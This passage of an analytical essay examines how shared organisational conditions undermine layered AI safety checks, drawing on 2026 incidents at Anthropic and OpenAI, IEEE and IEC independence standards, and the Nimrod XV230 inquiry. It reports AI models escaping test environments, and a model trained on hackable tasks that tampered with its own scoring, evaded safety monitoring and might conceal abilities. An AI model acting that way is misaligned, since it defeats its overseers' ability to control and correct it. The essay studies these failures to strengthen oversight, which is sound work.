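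Anthropic's explanation of the causes has shifted slightly. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In August it called them a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems, a readiness to explain away evidence and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also said that its internal security had not contributed, because the environment belonged to a partner and the models did not need to break out of anything. This is reasonable as far as Anthropic's own computers are concerned, but it does not cover the company's acknowledged failure to verify that the test was sealed or to watch it properly.

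### Training tasks that outpaced the checks

The clearest example of one organisational condition affecting several layers concerns Anthropic's training rather than its tests. AI companies train their models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring is flawed, a model can earn a high score without doing the task. This is called *reward hacking*, and it can teach a model to cheat more generally.

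By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Flawed tasks accumulated because a person had to judge each one that the monitors flagged. The company also found that some training runs had mistakenly rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which developers try to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the error to several software faults and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

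These conditions threatened two layers. Flawed tasks weaken safety training, and training on the chain of thought can make the reasoning monitors less reliable even if the monitors themselves don't change. Both problems came from the same system for producing training tasks. James Reason would probably have called the untidy code a latent condition, since it had built up unnoticed and each change may have been harmless on its own. However, Anthropic does not claim that its monitors became less effective.

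Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Reason's 2000 article describes a similar problem with alarms that nobody trusts. The reviewers may have been overloaded, but Anthropic gives no reason for their mistakes.

In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its isolated environment, tamper with its own scoring and try to get round safety monitoring. Other Anthropic models, including the same model before this training, misbehaved less. Flawed training can therefore remove one layer of protection and also produce a model that may attack the others.

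The experiment does not explain the July incidents. Anthropic chose those 80 tasks because they were faulty, whereas it had removed many of the faults from the mixture its ordinary models trained on. The company hypothesises that the remaining faults were at least partly related to the incidents, but its public models behaved better in the same simulations, which is some evidence against a large effect.

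### The change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need as they become more capable. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic Abandons Core AI Safety Promise*, which summarises a TIME report, the new version dropped a requirement to guarantee in advance that the protections would be adequate. Anthropic instead promised to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and believed the risk of catastrophe was significant.

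This kind of rule affects several layers because it determines when the company must wait for them. Under the old promise, any unfinished safeguard was a reason to stop. Under the new one, a company that considers itself second could continue even if its filters, monitoring and containment were all behind schedule. The promise to match competitors also ties the minimum standard to other companies' behaviour, so it could fall if they lowered their standards.

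This is only a potential weakness, because the rule does not make a hole in any safeguard. Anthropic's accounts do not link the rewrite to the July incidents. The earliest took place about two months after the change, but Anthropic attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding over an internet connection, which could also have happened under the old policy.

Anthropic defended the change by saying that it could not make unilateral commitments, according to the article's headline. If a relatively careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may end up with the most advanced systems. In August, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. This argument is about competition and, whatever its merits, does not make an unfinished safeguard safer.

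### When the company stops itself

Layers of safeguards that share an owner do not necessarily fail together, because a company may still interrupt its own work for the sake of safety, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after its staff saw signs of reward hacking. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

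After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and decided to assess its models' behaviour in smaller training runs and tests before starting the largest one. It reported significant costs and delays.

OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can put safety ahead of its schedule even when that means a significant sacrifice. It is weaker evidence of how a developer behaves in ordinary times, because it came within weeks of the company disclosing the break-in, when safety was getting unusual attention. Anthropic's decisions in February and April are more informative, since they came before its incidents were known. The rollback lost only three days of training, but the freeze was a considerable sacrifice for a company that was producing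 new tasks as fast as it could.

All of this is consistent with the idea of a shared organisational condition, which makes joint failures more likely but not inevitable. However, it counts against the stronger view that a developer cannot be trusted to enforce any limit on itself.

### Repairs that reach every layer

One organisation that owns all the safeguards can repair many of them at once. After the incident, OpenAI began requiring reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which models use software tools, if the models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved. Separate companies would have had to agree on such a rule first. In the hospital model too, improving every existing check during bad periods helped far more than adding another.

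OpenAI now also expects its staff to pause the work when one of the most serious alarms goes off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue. The company is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve its restart, which suggests that these responsibilities were not clear enough before.

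Shared ownership should also make information easier to share. OpenAI's staff could search millions of records from past training and tests for signs of the same behaviour, which few outsiders could do. But information that one team held in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response for this reason. A central group is less likely to miss a connection between two alarms, but if it misjudges one, there may be no other group able to object.

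In April, as part of a company-wide security campaign, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Most teams had met them by early summer. The campaign strengthened many parts of the company at once, but in Anthropic's words, "What this work missed was evaluations". The omission left the hacking tests without several layers that the company was improving elsewhere.

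Some of the new repairs create new dependencies. Anthropic built an automated classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, then put a similar one into its higher-risk training tasks. If the two classifiers share a blind spot, both may miss the same dangerous habit, first in training and then in the test that follows. OpenAI is using its own models to search for weaknesses in the isolation around its research, and Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model being tested try to escape before the real test begins. A model may find faults that people would miss, but one that has learned to conceal its abilities could leave out the most useful ones. Anthropic recommends close human supervision for these trials and, ideally, a second isolated environment around the first.

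## Outside checks and what makes them independent

Replacing one of the hospital's four checks with one that the hospital's own condition cannot affect cuts the risk that all four fail from 0.0092 to 0.0017. That is a good reason to ask an outsider to do one of the checks. But outsiders can miss the same things as insiders, as when Anthropic and its outside testing partner both overlooked the same open internet connection.

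A partly independent checker provides only part of the benefit. Suppose an outside inspector replaces one of the hospital's checks but works largely from records that the hospital's staff prepare. The inspector misses 7.5 per cent of errors when the hospital is in its good state and 32.5 per cent in its poor state, still an average of 10 per cent. All four checks then fail together with probability 0.0054, so the hospital gets about half the benefit of a fully independent inspector.

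### Staff, authority and money

Software engineers have a standard for this problem, IEEE 1012. It covers verification (checking that a system matches its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). The definitions below come from the 2005 edition (IEEE, 2005), and the current edition is IEEE (2025).

*Technical independence* means that the checkers had no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they test it first, because a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the software.

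*Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. That organisation decides what to examine, how and when. It reports its findings to the developers and to the managers of the whole programme at the same time, and the developers cannot approve or hold back the report.

*Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. If they did, they could spend it on their own problems, and the checkers would have to stop before finishing.

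IEEE grades five common arrangements on these three tests.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
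| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, working side by side with the project team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form for software whose failure could kill people. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies committee report on the space shuttle, describes the US Navy's use of it for Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. Both laboratories belonged to the Navy, so even in the classical form, the same defence budget cut may affect both the developer and the checker.

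The shuttle programme shows why the three tests are separate. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center passed the managerial test because it reported to the centre's director rather than to the shuttle programme, but it failed the financial test because the programme paid for some of its checking. The committee also noted that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to reduce outside checking when large software changes make it most necessary.

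The committee thought internal checkers were especially likely to make errors of omission, because they share an organisation and a culture with the developers. IEEE warns that internal checkers may make the same assumptions that hid an error from the developers. In the hospital, a nurse from another ward might examine every form carefully and never ask why the forms have no space for the patient's own account.

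### More distance for greater hazards

The independence an assessor needs depends on the danger. IEC 61508, the electronic safety standard with the beta-factor checklist, has three degrees of independence: an independent person, department or organisation. The table follows the draft by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997). The degree needed depends on the possible harm for planning, installation and operation, and on the *safety integrity level* for design and construction. This level runs from 1 to 4 and rises with the reliability that the safety function needs.

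| Possible harm | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the more distant assessor is more appropriate if the design is complex or new, its features are not standardised, or the company has little experience with similar designs. All of these conditions apply to the most capable AI models, although the table was not written for them. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the 2010 edition's table for integrity levels, which still has two options at levels 2 and 3.

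Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains that the rule protects against people's tendency to confirm their own judgement, and reports that many companies discover gaps in independence only late in a project. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but its explanation fits the rule.

The standard lets a company use its own staff as an "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from those of the main developers, as Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional* confirms from the standard's text. This leaves a loophole for shared organisational conditions, because a separate division can resist pressure from the engineers it assesses but not from a board that cuts every division's budget or wants the product on sale by the spring.

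An assessor under IEC 61508 also has a wider task than a tester. The 61508 Association, an industry group, explains in its guide *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) that validation shows whether a finished system meets its requirements, whereas an assessor also asks whether the requirements are complete. The guide cites a British finding that specification errors caused almost half of serious incidents. Every layer built to a wrong specification inherits the error, and an assessor who only compares the product with the specification will miss it.

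### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody checked

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan eleven minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before it could reach Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes the two main inquiries. The air force's own board concluded that fuel had probably touched a hot air duct. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to examine how the aircraft came to be flying in that condition. He published his review in October 2009.

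The crew could do nothing about the fire. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that it started in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The remaining layers of protection were on the ground, and the most important was the *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It was meant to find dangers such as a hot duct close to fuel.

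Three parties worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, according to the review's summary as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the contractor, drew up the first two phases. Its customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, drew up the third. QinetiQ, another company, was the independent adviser. This arrangement looks sound on an organisation chart, because one company does the analysis, another reviews it and the customer decides whether to accept it.

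BAE left many hazards "Open" or "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work, and did not tell its customer, the project team, how many there were. The project team and the adviser, QinetiQ, were "lulled into a false sense of security", as quoted by Parallel Project Training. The project team approved BAE's work when it should not have, and QinetiQ failed to check BAE's conclusions properly, according to a press report copied in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

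Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption among the parties that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fault that destroys one aircraft every 30 years on average still has a 37 per cent chance of destroying none in a 30-year period. The Nimrods' work had also become harder with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so their past record was not a reliable guide to future safety.

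QinetiQ therefore had its own staff and managers, but it did not form its own understanding of the problem, which technical independence requires. An adviser who signs off the analyst's conclusions without examining them independently adds very little protection. The same kind of misplaced trust that let five teams pass the missiles at Minot operated here between three organisations.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling but did not rule out a leaking coupling. This uncertainty does little to help BAE, because in either case the fuel caught fire on the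 same duct, which the safety case should have identified as a hazard.

### Nimrod: cuts that reached the overseers

The project team was part of the logistics organisation of a ministry under financial pressure. Chapter 13 of the Nimrod Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, traces this pressure to a 1998 defence review. The logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years while going through repeated reorganisations.

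The same programme removed people who might have noticed a poor safety case. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force, let full airworthiness audits lapse and removed the tier of senior officers to whom the project team's leader, George Baber, had answered on airworthiness. Baber told the review that at times there was a "lack of supervision" and that he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave thought the cuts and changes partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them.

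The Inspectorate of Flight Safety, one of the checks later lost in the reorganisation, organised a review of the Nimrod fleet. Its reviewers warned in July 1998 of falling experience, low staffing and a conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands. Officials dismissed their concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". Passing the three IEEE tests would not have helped the reviewers, because somebody with authority still has to act on what a checker reports.

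The cuts are a shared organisational condition because they affected both the project team and its overseers. They do not explain why BAE concealed the state of its work or why QinetiQ failed to check it, as neither company was part of the ministry. They also did not create the hazard, which was an old design fault. A critical website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the decline in airworthiness began before 1998 and that Haddon-Cave ignored audits showing this. If that is right, the defence review made an existing weakness worse, but the later loss of posts and audits would still have reduced scrutiny of the safety case.

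Independence was one of Haddon-Cave's four principles for military aviation, along with leadership, people and simplicity. According to UK MAA (2014), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up a Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010. In a statement, Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*) welcomed it as a new independent authority under a three-star officer. The authority is separate from the teams that buy and maintain aircraft but is still part of the ministry, so it meets the managerial test of independence much better than the financial one.

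### Different companies, one model

IEEE's tests are based on the assumption that people from separate organisations make different mistakes. That assumption is weaker when developers and checkers both use AI. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two companies could pass all three tests and still share blind spots, because they use the same model or models trained on much the same public data.

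Ghanem proposes to measure independence directly, using the mathematics that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. An auditor would divide the rate at which a checker misses the developer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that somebody else planted. The ratio is 1 if the developer and checker fail independently. Suppose a developer's system produces a flaw in 10 per cent of tasks, and an AI checker misses 10 per cent of planted flaws but 40 per cent of the developer's. The ratio is then 4. Multiplying the developer's flaw rate by the checker's miss rate on planted flaws would suggest that 1 per cent of tasks end with an undetected flaw, but the true figure is 4 per cent.

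The evidence so far comes from pairs and groups of AI systems that do the same job. In one preprint that Ghanem summarises, researchers used five coding agents and 23 models to write 48 programs to one specification. The programs often failed together where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another preprint, a vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. A further study found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem hypothesises that AI systems that build, defend and test the same software fail together, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

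Tools that work differently, such as mathematical proofs and programs that detect memory errors, share fewer blind spots with a language model. But they only check software against a stated property, not whether that property was the right one to require. Ghanem leaves that decision to people, but adds that people who read a model's verdict first tend to adopt its assumptions. The remedy is for reviewers to form a judgement before seeing the model's, which resembles hiding earlier approvals from the hospital's last checker.

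An outside evaluator of an AI company should therefore say which models it uses to read records or grade answers. If it uses the company's own model, IEEE's rule on shared tools applies, and the evaluator should first find out what that model misses.

### Checks on AI developers in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pledged to do the same.

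The word "embedded" is misleading for readers of IEEE 1012, where it refers to checks by the developer's own staff, the lowest grade of independence. Outsiders who work inside the company are closer to IEEE's integrated form, but only if their own organisation, rather than the company, controls their budget, their choice of work and their reports.

METR's review of the Hugging Face incident shows the difference, because the review period it had agreed with OpenAI did not cover the first warning in May. An embedded evaluator would have been there in May, but would have helped only if they could read the security team's records without asking for them.

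The table applies the tests to four kinds of check. It also shows whether anybody has to listen to each one, a question the Nimrod reviewers of 1998 raise.

| Check | Who pays and chooses | What the checker can see | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless it gives up control of the budget and the appointment | Potentially the most, including work in progress | Only if the company grants it |
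| British and American government institutes | Governments | What the developer agrees to share | None |
| External auditor under the White House accord | Depends on a voluntary promise by the company | Depends on the same promise | None in law |
| European Commission | The Commission, which may also appoint independent experts | Documents, and access to the model and its source code on request | It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but does not approve models in advance |

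Government institutes are financially independent because developers cannot cut their budgets, and the institutes can choose their own methods. But they depend on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes an institute's findings could offer less next time. This gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that dismissed an inconvenient auditor would break a public promise but no law. Public promises have some force, especially when rivals have made the same ones, but a company can revise them when circumstances change, as Anthropic did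 when it rewrote its scaling policy in February.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act (2024), including through fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not depend on developers for money or for permission to examine a model. However, the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and it is much less clear how far it applies to a model that a company is still testing internally.

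That gap matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so a power to block releases would have come too late for Hugging Face. The 61508 Association's guide similarly says that in factories the assessment must take place before anyone introduces the hazard. For an AI model that can attack computers, the hazard begins with the first test that gives it the tools to do so.

American states have also turned to audits. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits. This arrangement gives the checker official standing, but a developer that can choose among several bodies may choose the most lenient. The attorney general's power to withdraw a designation would offer some protection. AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would have created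 a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. QinetiQ would easily have qualified for such a register, but a record of complaints might eventually expose an adviser that signs without checking.

Illinois has its own audit measure, SB 315. A company cannot legally skip an audit that a statute requires, but the requirement does not by itself make the auditor independent. A company that selects and pays its auditor can still replace one that asks too many questions. A law could address this by having a public body appoint the auditor and collect the fee from the company.

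### One contractor, several developers

Irregular's clients Anthropic, Meta and Google have all had incidents in tests run with the firm. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, escaped from an environment inside OpenAI's own systems.

Irregular was involved in three of the four incidents, but how strongly this suggests a pattern depends on its share of the market. If it supplied half of all such tests, it would be involved in at least three of four incidents 31 per cent of the time by chance alone. If it supplied a fifth, the figure would be under 3 per cent. Incidents that share a contractor also don't necessarily share a fault. For instance, the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's incidents may have been specific to its contract.

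A shared contractor makes simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose a contractor's mistake leaves a client's tests open to the internet in 2 per cent of years. If three developers use three unconnected contractors, the chance that all three are exposed in the same year is 8 in a million. If they share one contractor that makes the same mistake for all of them, the chance is 2 per cent. The average number of exposed developers is the same in both cases, so no single company has a reason to worry about the difference, but governments do, because three simultaneous failures may be much harder to contain than three in different years.

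The same position gives a contractor an advantage as a checker, because it can notice that two clients have made the same mistake, and one correction can protect all its clients. That depends on whether its contracts allow it to share what it finds, and a firm may hesitate to tell one client about another's embarrassing mistake.

A public body would have fewer reasons to hesitate. The American nuclear regulator pools records of joint failures from every plant, so that one plant's experience can change the estimates for the rest. No single plant has enough events to make these estimates from its own records. AI developers are in a similar position. One company may have only a handful of serious incidents, and a fault that looks like bad luck there may look like a common cause when it appears at three companies.

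Collecting reports would not have been enough in 2026, because Anthropic did not know of its own incidents until it searched its records in July. To link the failures earlier, an outsider would have needed permission to search several developers' test records for the same signs, such as connections to addresses outside the test. But that outsider would become a single point of failure, since a weakness in its search would affect every company that relied on it.

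### Objections to outside checks

Outside checkers know less about a system than the people who work on it. IEEE accepts that internal checkers' understanding of the system and its software can outweigh their lack of objectivity. The 61508 Association wants assessors to understand the work they assess in depth, because the worst omissions tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed, and people working beyond their experience often do not realise what they are missing. Haddon-Cave likewise complained that consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced large quantities of paper for military safety cases and charged the ministry large sums for it.

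He recommended separating the writing of a safety case from the judging of it. The ministry would write its own safety cases, with much more help from front-line staff, and a regulator with enough competent people would oversee the result. An AI developer could do the same, with its own engineers describing how a test environment works and an outsider trying to break out of it. Some outsiders also know things a developer does not, because they have seen how other companies' systems failed.

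Outside checks are also slower. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further checkers are from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings take to arrive. Hugging Face's intruders needed only three days, so an auditor who visits once a year would be useless against an attack in progress. Only people on the spot can stop a test in time, but outsiders can examine the rules for stopping, run drills, and find out afterwards why someone let an alarm pass. Outsiders who work alongside the developers respond faster but lose some of their fresh view of the problem.

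The 61508 Association advises assessors to treat an assessment as a collaboration, and to be less critical and more understanding if the team becomes defensive. This is sensible advice for getting information, but an assessor who follows it for years may end up sharing the team's confidence. Companies could reduce this risk by replacing embedded evaluators regularly, though each newcomer would then have to learn the system.

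The most serious objection to outside checks is that they blur responsibility, which invites what Sagan called shirking. Each party to the Nimrod safety case could leave the hard work to the others, and a developer might similarly relax its own checks once an auditor has approved them.

In the hospital model, adding a fifth, fully independent check that misses one error in ten cuts the risk by a factor of ten. To cancel that benefit, insiders would have to relax so much that the four existing checks missed about 98 per cent of errors in bad times, instead of 55. A fifth checker who trusts the other four adds almost nothing, and even a slight relaxation by insiders then leaves the hospital worse off. The Air Force believed that a capable outside team gave developers an incentive to work more carefully rather than relax. But the Air Force had paid for such teams, and the committee gave no measurements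 to support this belief.

Clear assignment of duties answers part of the objection. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces name the people in their front-line commands who are responsible for safety, so that a regulator's approval does not relieve them of that responsibility. Ghanem argues for the same division with AI systems, with a named person who is responsible for the result and has the authority, information and time to stop the work. For a developer, this would mean that an executive signs for each dangerous test, while the outside evaluator signs only for having examined it and publishes its findings.
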